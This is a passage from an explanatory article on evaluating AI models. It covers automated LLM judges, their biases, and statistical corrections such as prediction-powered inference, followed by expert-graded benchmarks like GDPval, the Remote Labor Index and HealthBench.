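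## Automated judges and how human labels correct them

Unlike Arena's voters, an automated judge can read the airline's fare policy alongside each reply, and it costs far less than a hired rater. But the judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so judging more replies doesn't average the mistakes out. Evaluators can use a few hundred human labels to measure those mistakes and correct the final figure.

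### Writing and testing the judge's instructions

A judge's prompt contains the output, a criterion and a scale, often with reference material such as the fare policy. For the funeral question, the airline could reuse the question it asked its raters ("Does anything in the reply contradict the policy shown?"), with the same rulings for doubtful cases and the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". The judge should assess sympathy in a separate prompt. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, cites evidence that putting several rubrics into one prompt and tuning them together works poorly.

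Automated judges tend to score more like people when they are asked to give a reason with each verdict. However, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, the studies behind this finding did not check whether the judges based their verdicts on the reasons they stated. Reasons can help an engineer spot a badly worded criterion, but a convincing reason is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

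The judge also has to use the same definitions and scale as the raters, or comparing their scores means little. SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, is a common test for judges. Its raters saw five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, following instructions that defined it as well-written, grammatical sentences. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* looked at three later papers that tested judges on these ratings. One wrote its own definition and used a scale of 1 to 3, another kept the definition but also tried a scale of 1 to 100, and the third gave no definition. If a judge disagrees with the raters in such a test, the changed instructions may be the reason.

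Engineers usually improve a judge by reading its disagreements with people and rewriting the prompt. The judge then fits the items they looked at, so its measured error on those items is lower than its true error. To measure the error accurately, engineers have to hold out some labels, as Nubank did. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even informal tweaking counts as tuning.

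### Order, length and family

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* lists many older studies of order and length bias in judges, but recent measurements of either are harder to find. GPT-5.5 rarely changed its verdict when it judged AI and human peer reviews in both orders, but the AI reviews won so easily that order had little chance to matter. Other teams can also test for order bias by judging each pair in both orders, and for length bias by comparing the judge with human labels separately for long and short replies.

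*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) provides more recent evidence that judges favour their own model's answers. Eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight did this, including those whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. Neither the quality of the answers nor their position explained the effect.

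*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found the same bias in five of six judges. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed almost none, possibly because its bias varies by subject. In an earlier study, it strongly favoured its own programming answers but not its own medical ones. The bias can also extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of text about images, found a preference in nine of 12 pairings of different models built on Qwen.

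Not every test finds that judges favour models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of individual judges reporting fewer failures for those models. This may be because a specific question about harm leaves less room for favouritism than a ranking of overall quality, though the study didn't test that explanation.

A judge from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may still miss the same errors as the chatbot. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, whoever made them. Adding a tenth model to the panel of nine judges described earlier would probably not have exposed many of the errors that all nine shared. People or a written source had to supply the right answers.

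### Agreement with people is not validity

Most researchers justify a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* objects that this establishes only convergent validity, which means agreement with another measure of the same thing. Such agreement is useful only if the other measure is valid, and human ratings of generated text often come from vague instructions, undefined criteria or raters without the right expertise. A judge that matches such ratings can repeat their errors, for example by learning the 90-day rule from the airline's staff.

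Many of the weaknesses this 2025 position paper lists come from older models, but its central argument doesn't depend on how good the models are. The argument supports having the fares specialist label the calibration sample with the policy at hand, and checking the resulting scores against something external, such as complaints that staff later uphold. It isn't a reason to go back to human raters for everything, because it applies equally to human ratings made without a judge.

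### When more than one label is right

Some replies have no single correct label. The reply "Usually arranged before travel" could reasonably pass or fail until the airline decides which is right. Forcing raters to choose one label hides this ambiguity and can lead a team to pick the wrong automated judge.

Suppose that 50 of 100 replies are clear and that raters would accept either verdict on the other 50. When forced to choose, the raters pass all 50 doubtful replies. Judge A also passes all of them but gets ten clear ones wrong. Judge B gets every clear reply right but fails 30 of the doubtful ones.

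| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the raters' forced choices | 90% | 70% |
| Verdicts that the raters would accept | 90% | 100% |

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the judges that did best under forced-choice validation could be among the worst under other measures, because people and models settle ambiguous cases differently. Letting raters mark every verdict they would accept avoids the problem. A correction based on forced choices will instead estimate what these raters would choose when forced, and so will reproduce their habit of passing doubtful replies.

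### A false finding from a good judge

Even when the labels are sound and agreement is high, raw judge scores can produce false results. Arawjo took 860 essays by English learners, on four topics that trained raters had scored almost equally. Six language models also scored the essays, and their average agreed well with the raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa of 0.66). In a standard test, the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores did not (p = 0.47).

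The models had mostly overrated one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. An error that small barely lowers agreement, but across hundreds of essays it looks like a real effect. In Arawjo's simulations with scores from 1 to 5, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error agrees closely with people, but any consistent bias it has is also easier to mistake for a result.

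### Subtracting the judge's bias

Suppose the airline's judge scores 10,000 replies and passes 80% of them. The usual margin of error is 0.8 percentage points, but it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. The airline therefore draws another 400 replies at random from the same conversations and has both the judge and human raters score them.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
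| Judge passes | 276 | 44 | 320 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 288 | 112 | 400 |

The judge passed 44 replies that people failed and failed 12 that people passed. It therefore passed 32 too many overall, or 8% of the sample. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, subtracts this bias from the judge's pass rate:

$$0.80 - \frac{44 - 12}{400} = 0.72$$

The method needs a random sample, so that the judge's average error on the 400 replies is a fair estimate of its average error on the 10,000. It works even if no one knows why the judge errs.

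The PPI estimate matches the raters' 72% pass rate on the 400 replies only because the judge passed exactly 80% of both sets. If the judge had passed 82% of the 10,000, the 400 replies would probably have been a little worse than usual, and PPI would have raised the estimate to 74% to adjust for that.

This information narrows the margin of error. Using the human labels alone, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{400}} = 4.4 \text{ points}$$

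For PPI, count the judge's error on a reply as +1 if it wrongly passes the reply, −1 if it wrongly fails it, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these errors is 56/400 − 0.08² = 0.1336. The margin combines the uncertainty about the judge's pass rate with the uncertainty about its bias:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1336}{400}} = 3.7 \text{ points}$$

The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same margin without a judge. The variance under the last square root is 0.00035, so the effective sample size is 0.72 × 0.28 / 0.00035 = 576, compared with the 400 human labels used.

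The gain is modest for a judge that agrees with people 86% of the time, but a judge that passed every reply would agree with them 72% of the time and add no information. Having the judge score more replies would barely help, since even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample size only to about 604. Halving both kinds of mistake the judge makes would raise it to about 1,065, so the airline would do better to improve the judge.

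### Correcting from the judge's error rates

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, also gives 72%, using a different calculation. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Here it requires sensitivity, the share of good replies the judge passes (276/288, or 95.8%), and specificity, the share of bad replies the judge fails (68/112, or 60.7%).

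If *θ* is the true share of good replies, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, the judge's pass rate *p* consists of the good replies it passes and the bad ones it misses:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.607 - 1}{0.958 + 0.607 - 1} = 0.72$$

The denominator, 0.565, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any sampling error in the numerator. Here the margin is 5.5 points, wider than the airline would get from its 400 labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is less precise than PPI unless the judge is perfect.

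### How much weight to give the judge

Plain PPI can also give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, especially when faults are rare. Suppose people pass 95% of replies and the judge disagrees with them on 8%. The human labels have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, while the judge's errors have a variance of about 0.08. The correction then adds more uncertainty than the judge removes, even though the judge agrees with people on 92% of replies.

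A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate and adds an adjustment, multiplied by a weight *λ*:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{large}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here *Ȳ* is the pass rate that people gave the calibration sample, and the two *p̂* terms are the judge's pass rates on the large set and the calibration sample. A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. With *n* judged replies and *m* calibration replies, the weight that minimises the variance is

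$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m} \times \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{\text{Var}(\hat Y)} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}400} \times \frac{0.69 - 0.72 \times 0.80}{0.80 \times 0.20} \approx 0.69$$

where *Y* is the human label and *Ŷ* the judge's verdict, and 0.69 in the numerator is the share of replies that both passed (276/400). The weight comes to 0.69 too, by coincidence. With it, the margin falls to 3.4 points.

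| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Human labels it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.8 points | None, because the bias remains |
| Human labels alone | 72% | 4.4 points | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 72% | 5.5 points | 253 |
| PPI | 72% | 3.7 points | 576 |
| PPI++ | 72% | 3.4 points | 653 |

A team can estimate the benefit of PPI++ before paying for labels. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, then

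$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}}$$

In the example, *ρ*² is 0.40, which Arawjo recommends as a minimum. Arawjo also suggests dropping any judge below 0.2. For pass-or-fail labels, *ρ*² values of 0.40 and 0.2 correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.4.

### Labels that were not chosen at random

A team that sends people the replies its automated judge is unsure about already has many human labels, but most of them are for the judge's hardest cases. The team can still use these labels to correct the judge's scores if it knows how likely each reply was to be chosen for human review.

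Suppose the airline's judge passes 8,000 replies and fails 2,000. Raters check a random one in 50 of the passes and a random one in ten of the failures. They reject 22 of the 160 passes and overturn 30 of the 200 failures. If these counts are combined without adjusting for the different sampling rates, the judge appears too strict by 8 replies in 360, and the correction would wrongly raise the pass rate from 80% to 82%.

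Each label has to count for all the replies it represents. The 22 wrong passes represent 22 × 50 = 1,100 replies, and the 30 wrong failures represent 30 × 10 = 300. The judge therefore passed 800 too many of the 10,000 replies, and the corrected pass rate is 72% again. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each weight is one divided by the chance of selection.

Weighting cannot correct for replies that had no chance of selection, such as those the judge passed when people review only its failures. Very small chances also cause problems, because a single mislabelled reply with a weight of 1,000 could shift the whole estimate.

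In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) describe GLIDE, an open-source library that chooses items for labelling and calculates the weighted estimates. They tested it on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations with AI assistants that experts had marked safe or risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated 65.5% of the conversations risky, 13 percentage points more than the experts did. With 100 expert labels, GLIDE's intervals met their stated confidence level and were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the labels alone. Getting equally narrow intervals without the judge would have taken between 143 and 157 expert labels.

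Having people label the conversations on which the judge was least confident worked about as well as dividing the labels among subjects such as finance and programming. A conversation's subject is usually easier to determine than the judge's confidence, so a team could start by dividing labels by subject.

### Results on real data

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the approach on machine translation, where the aim is usually to compare two systems. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so the saving is large only when the correlation is high.

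| Correlation of score differences | Human labels saved | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

MetricX, a trained translation metric, and BLEU, an older count of matching words, both narrowed the confidence intervals, but MetricX narrowed them much more. Even a metric that ranked translations backwards could reduce the number of human labels needed, since the correction would give it a negative weight. Without correction, the 95% intervals from GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

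Gao and colleagues also found that the corrected comparison is more precise when both systems translate the same texts and people score both versions. Using different texts for each system raised its variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

Divekar's results come from product search at Amazon, where the measure was the share of relevant products among the first four results. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would achieve alone. Those judgments cost $946, a high price for the equivalent of 18 more labelled queries. Most of that spending was unnecessary, since judging 3,000 queries worked almost as well.

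In a live search system, the same method ranked three versions using 100 human labels and two hours of expert time. A customer trial confirmed the order, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. The uncorrected judge could not distinguish the three versions. The correct ranking could be luck, since a random guess would be right one time in six, but few studies check their estimates against customer trials.

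In these studies and in Arawjo's essays, where 30 labels per topic were as informative with the judge as 47 without it, judges reduced the number of human labels needed by 30% to 40%. Weaker judges may not reduce it at all. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to predict Arena votes on three pairs of models, with human labels for a tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per pair). The judges' *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. By the ordinary formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so adding the judges did not make the estimates more precise.

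PPI++ is the best default for pass-or-fail labels. Chen and colleagues show that with large samples, no standard method that makes equally few assumptions can be more precise. For scores on a scale, they get better results by learning the score people tend to give for each judge score, because the difference between a judge's 4 and 5 may mean more than the difference between its 2 and 3.

When there are few human labels, accepting a little bias can make an estimate more accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the labelled sample makes plausible. This prevents a few odd labels from producing implausible error rates. On toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared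 with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The advantage was largest with few labels and should disappear as labels accumulate, because the bias can remain while the other methods keep improving.

### How few labels are too few

The formulas for margins of error rely on approximations that fail in small samples. Gao and colleagues found in simulations that the standard PPI test could produce too many false positives when labels were scarce. They propose a permutation test instead, which randomly flips the signs of the score differences many times to estimate how large a gap chance would produce.

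Arawjo's software, evalstats, takes a spreadsheet of results, draws a random sample for people to label, and uses their labels to correct the comparison. It does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. Merad and colleagues recommend about 50 labels in every group before using the usual formula. Below that, GLIDE uses the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Arawjo advises against most bootstrap intervals below 100 items because they were too narrow in simulations. The GLIDE paper's own bootstrap test used 500 labels, so it doesn't show whether the intervals are reliable with so few labels. A team with 20 labels per group should probably merge groups or collect more labels.

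If the judge matches people on every item in a small labelled sample, say 30 items, PPI assumes it makes no errors and reports a margin of error that is far too small. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the sample, one where the judge is wrongly lenient and one where it is wrongly strict, and disclosing them.

### When a calibration sample expires

A calibration sample describes one judge's errors on one model's outputs for one group of users. When any of these changes, a correction based on that sample may be wrong.

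A new judge is the easiest change to handle because it needs no new human labels. The team runs it on the same labelled replies and recalculates the correction. The judge's provider may also update the model without changing its name, so it is worth rerunning the judge on those replies regularly.

A new chatbot usually needs new human labels because a judge's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the model being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for different models, using exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as the judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

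Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put the older Gemma behind Qwen, so a judge's errors don't always favour its own family.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing a calibration sample. A clear difference is a reason not to share, but the lack of one doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the difference in *J* was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction still produced a false gap of 8.9 points.

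Changes in what users ask are easier to miss, because the judge and chatbot stay the same. Suppose the airline's judge overstates the pass rate by 2 points on baggage questions and by 20 on refund questions, and a third of questions are about refunds and the rest about baggage. The overall bias is 8 points. If a strike doubles the share of refund questions, the bias rises to 14 points, and subtracting the old 8 leaves the estimate 6 points too high. Merad and colleagues say the method's assumptions usually fail because the labels were collected earlier than the outputs they correct.

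Labelling a few dozen random replies every week keeps the correction current, but repeated checks create false alarms. Even if the true rate never changes, at least one of a year's 52 weekly 95% intervals will miss it about 93% of the time. GLIDE's monitor uses wider limits that keep the total risk of a false alarm fixed however often the team checks. The monitor averages all the weeks so far, so it reacts slowly to a sudden decline after a long period of good results. Merad and colleagues note that averaging only the recent weeks makes it more sensitive again.

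## Expert grading of long professional tasks

Correcting an automated judge takes a few hundred human labels. That is practical when each label takes four minutes, but a professional can take more than an hour to label a single financial model or set of engineering drawings. OpenAI's GDPval, published in October 2025, is the best-known attempt to collect such labels in bulk. It compares AI models' work with that of professionals in the same job.

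### How GDPval chose its experts and tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, and audio and video technicians. From each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, the researchers picked the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work.

They then recruited people with at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks.

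The experts built tasks from their own work experience. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished deliverable made by the expert. In one, a sound technician must draw a one-page plan of a touring band's stage, showing every microphone and monitor. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

A language model checked each task for obvious faults, such as missing files or a job that would take five minutes. A generalist confirmed that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the work and that a colleague could do it with the material provided. A third reviewer then sent comments back to the author until the task was good enough. Each task received at least three human reviews, and five on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published grading covers 220 of them, five per occupation.

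This checking makes the tasks realistic in content but unusually clear. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval therefore measures how well a model carries out a clear brief, but provides little evidence of whether the model could work out the brief for itself.

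### What it costs to grade one model

For the grading, experts from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt:

$$220 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}980 \text{ comparisons per model}$$

That is about a year's full-time work for one person, at just over an hour each. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, worth $86 at median wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. An expert who has already read the files should be quicker the next time, but professionals this experienced charge more than the median wage.

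Ranking several deliverables together saves money. An expert who ranks a person's spreadsheet alongside four models' versions reads the request once and produces four comparisons with the human work. But as in any ranking task, these comparisons carry less information than four made separately.

OpenAI used the same timings to estimate whether models save professionals time. Suppose an expert lets a model try a task, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't good enough. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for the review, *H* for doing the job by hand and *w* for the model's win rate, the expected time is

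$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

Experts took 404 minutes to do the job by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so trying the model first saves time only if it succeeds more than about 27% of the time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and would have slowed the experts down, while GPT-5 won 39.0% and would have made them about 1.12 times as fast. The estimate doesn't include the harm from a disastrous mistake.

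### What 71% agreement supports

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI's experimental automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The agreement measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner.

For a model that is level with the professionals, two graders choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time. The experts beat chance by 21 points and the automated grader by 16, so the grader is only five points behind the experts, but its margin over chance is about three-quarters of theirs. Both agreement rates were highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so agreement is likely to fall as models improve.

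To see how disagreement affects a win rate, suppose that one deliverable in each pair really is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability *a*. Two experts then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², and 71% agreement implies that *a* is about 82%. If the model's work is really better on a share *w* of tasks, and there are no ties, the measured win rate is

$$0.5 + (2a-1)(w-0.5) \approx 0.5 + 0.65\,(w-0.5)$$

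A model that is better on 60% of tasks would score about 56%, and one that is better on 30% would score 37%. Errors of this kind pull every score towards 50%, which raises the score of any model that is worse than the professionals. If experts disagree because they value different things, the formula doesn't apply, and the win rate is just how often a professional would prefer the model's work.

Random error matters too. If the correlation between the nine comparisons on each task is 0.3 (a figure assumed for illustration), the usual correction for repeated ratings reduces the effective sample from 1,980 comparisons to about 580. The margin of error is then about 4 points either way. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, 3.8 points above that of o3, an older OpenAI model. (The paper counts only outright wins here, but includes ties in the total.) If the two models' results are treated as separate samples,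 GPT-5's lead could be anywhere from −2 to +9 points. Both models were tested on the same tasks, which narrows that range, but probably not enough to settle which model is better.

How ties are counted can matter as much as the sampling error. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, gives later GDPval results for two versions of GPT-5.2. The Pro version won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while the other won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by 10 points on wins alone but by only 3 if ties count as wins.

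Style can also bias grades, and extra comparisons don't average this bias out. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the deliverables unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model could have graded it more generously or harshly.

Appearance also legitimately affects the scores. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until OpenAI told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them. Those instructions, which also covered other formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 points. Clients would mind black squares, so the improvement was real, but it shows that a 5-point lead can come from page layout. Claude Opus 4.1, which was strongest on appearance, had the best overall result in the original study, winning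 or tying 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy.

A three-point lead on GDPval is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another. If a model leads by ten points, experts probably prefer its work, and their written reasons can show why.

How badly a model loses also matters. OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% for catastrophic failures such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better.

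### Judging freelance work as a client would

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used 240 completed projects, including animations, product designs, floor plans and pieces of music. They paid freelancers for past projects, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished deliverable, and added some projects from other sources. The projects took professionals an average of 29 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633.

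Raters compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They rate it as not as good, as good, or better. Three raters judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is rated at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project but found that a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

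The form presents the professional's deliverable as the reference, so raters know which one it is. A rater who expects AI work to be poor can therefore mark it down, which is harder to do in GDPval.

The reported agreement of 94.4% is higher than GDPval's 71%, but much of it could arise by chance because nearly every deliverable failed. The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, and two raters who each accepted a random 2% of deliverables without opening them would agree 96% of the time. If the 94.4% is the share of rater pairs with the same verdict, the three raters must have split on about 8% of deliverables. Only about 2% passed, so in most of those splits one rater accepted the work and two did not. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable marked as a success, which removes false passes but not false failures.

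When raters compared two AI deliverables and chose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against about 33% expected by chance. They rarely picked opposite winners, so most disagreements were over whether the two were tied.

Raters took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a deliverable against the professional's work, and were asked to take no more than 20. Three raters can therefore grade all 240 projects in about 137 hours of combined work. This is a small fraction of the time GDPval needs, even though its projects are much shorter on average. Many of the early failures were quick to spot. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, and a rater can quickly see that a video lasts eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client ordered.

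As AI work improves, graders need more time to find its flaws. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two developers, shows an engagement ring designed by Claude Fable 5. The ring looks much better than those designed by earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement among raters to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced raters and giving them more time.

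### Physicians write the rubric and a model applies it

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses its experts at an earlier stage. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against them, and OpenAI checked this grader against physicians' judgments afterwards.

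*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and an answer either meets it or doesn't. In an invented rubric for a question about chest pain, telling the person to call an ambulance earns 10 points, telling them not to drive earns 5, and suggesting that they wait to see whether the pain passes loses 8. An answer that recommends an ambulance but also suggests waiting an hour first scores 2 out of a possible 15 points.

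The 2026 version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which a clinician asks a model for help with professional work. Physicians again wrote a rubric for each case. The scoring also adjusts for answer length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for using criteria written and weighted by hand, without showing the evidence for their priorities. It proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines instead. The criticism of the weights is fair, since another panel of physicians could weight the same criteria differently and get a different ranking. However, guidelines help less with parts of a good answer that they don't cover, such as asking the patient for a missing detail.

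| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to judge | 220 tasks of about 7 hours | 240 projects of about 29 hours | Answers in 5,000 conversations |
| Question | Which deliverable is better? | Would a client accept this as at least as good? | Which criteria does the answer meet? |
| Who decides | Three experts per attempt | Majority of three raters | GPT-4.1, using physicians' rubrics |
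| Is the source hidden? | Yes, apart from clues in the style | No | The score involves no comparison |
| Human hours per new model | About 2,000 to 3,600 | About 137 | Almost none |

HealthBench is by far the cheapest to repeat because physicians have already written its scoring criteria. But a score of 60% shows only that an answer earned 60% of the possible points, not whether a doctor would have done better.

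### Which professional to compare with

A comparison with human work depends on which human did it. GDPval has a reference point for human-level performance, because a model as good as the experts should win as often as it loses. The Remote Labor Index has none. If a second competent freelancer redid all 240 projects, raters would surely reject some of the results, just as the maintainers in METR's study rejected some human changes. An automation rate of 100% is therefore probably the wrong definition of human level, but nobody knows what a second freelancer would score. To estimate this, 40 of the projects could be commissioned again for about $25,000 at the average price, and raters could judge the new work without knowing that a person had made it.

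Professionals also use AI themselves now. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) reran the 220 GDPval tasks with two sets of human deliverables, one by experts working alone and one by experts using AI. The experts with AI needed about 23% less time. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as the unaided work. An automated judge made these comparisons, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A company deciding whether to replace its staff with a model should still compare the model with the staff as they work today, including any AI they use.

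### Results in late 2026

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The best agent of October 2025 completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and by July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November, gives 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These percentages correspond to 99, 51 and 50 projects. Fable 5.2's 95% interval runs from about 35% to 48%, well above the other two scores.

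Some of the rise in scores comes from giving the agents more resources. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had a one-hour limit, and Scale Labs, the index's other developer, lists a budget of $30 per task on its leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 or $150, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Customers can provide the same resources, so the higher scores are real, but they reflect the whole setup as well as the model.

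Higher automation rates also make rater agreement more informative. If two raters each passed 41% of the work at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94% agreement would now be far above chance. In July, Scale Labs still quoted the original 94.4% agreement rate and gave no confidence intervals for the automation rates.

GDPval, by contrast, now runs mostly without experts. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, has its own version, GDPval-AA, in which language models compare AI deliverables in pairs. Brand and Burnham point out that the first version of GDPval-AA included no human deliverables, so it could rank models but not compare them with professionals. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a June 2026 revision replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of three and set the score for the experts' work at roughly 1,000 points.

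The current leaders on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* are Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score has an interval of about ±26 points, so the three are effectively tied. The scale is now anchored by a DeepSeek model set at 1,600. If the experts' work still rates near 1,000, the leader's rating implies that it would beat them in more than 99% of comparisons.

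That figure is hard to take literally. The highest human-graded result that Brand and Burnham list is 74%, counting ties as wins, for an older model in February. Ratings this far apart depend on the assumption that odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so a small preference for newer models' document layout could compound at every step.

The two tests also rank the models differently. Fable 5.2 has nearly twice Opus 5.5's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index but scores 36 points lower on GDPval-AA. The difference may come from the graders. It may also come from the work, since the index consists largely of design and multimedia projects and GDPval of office documents, or from the models' effort settings, which differed. Separating these explanations would require experts to grade both models on the GDPval tasks.

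Models look less capable in tests based on a single employer's needs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and held the models to the standards expected of staff. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the rubric in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch's tasks require a model to find its own context, which GDPval supplies in the prompt.

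### Removing the experts from the grading

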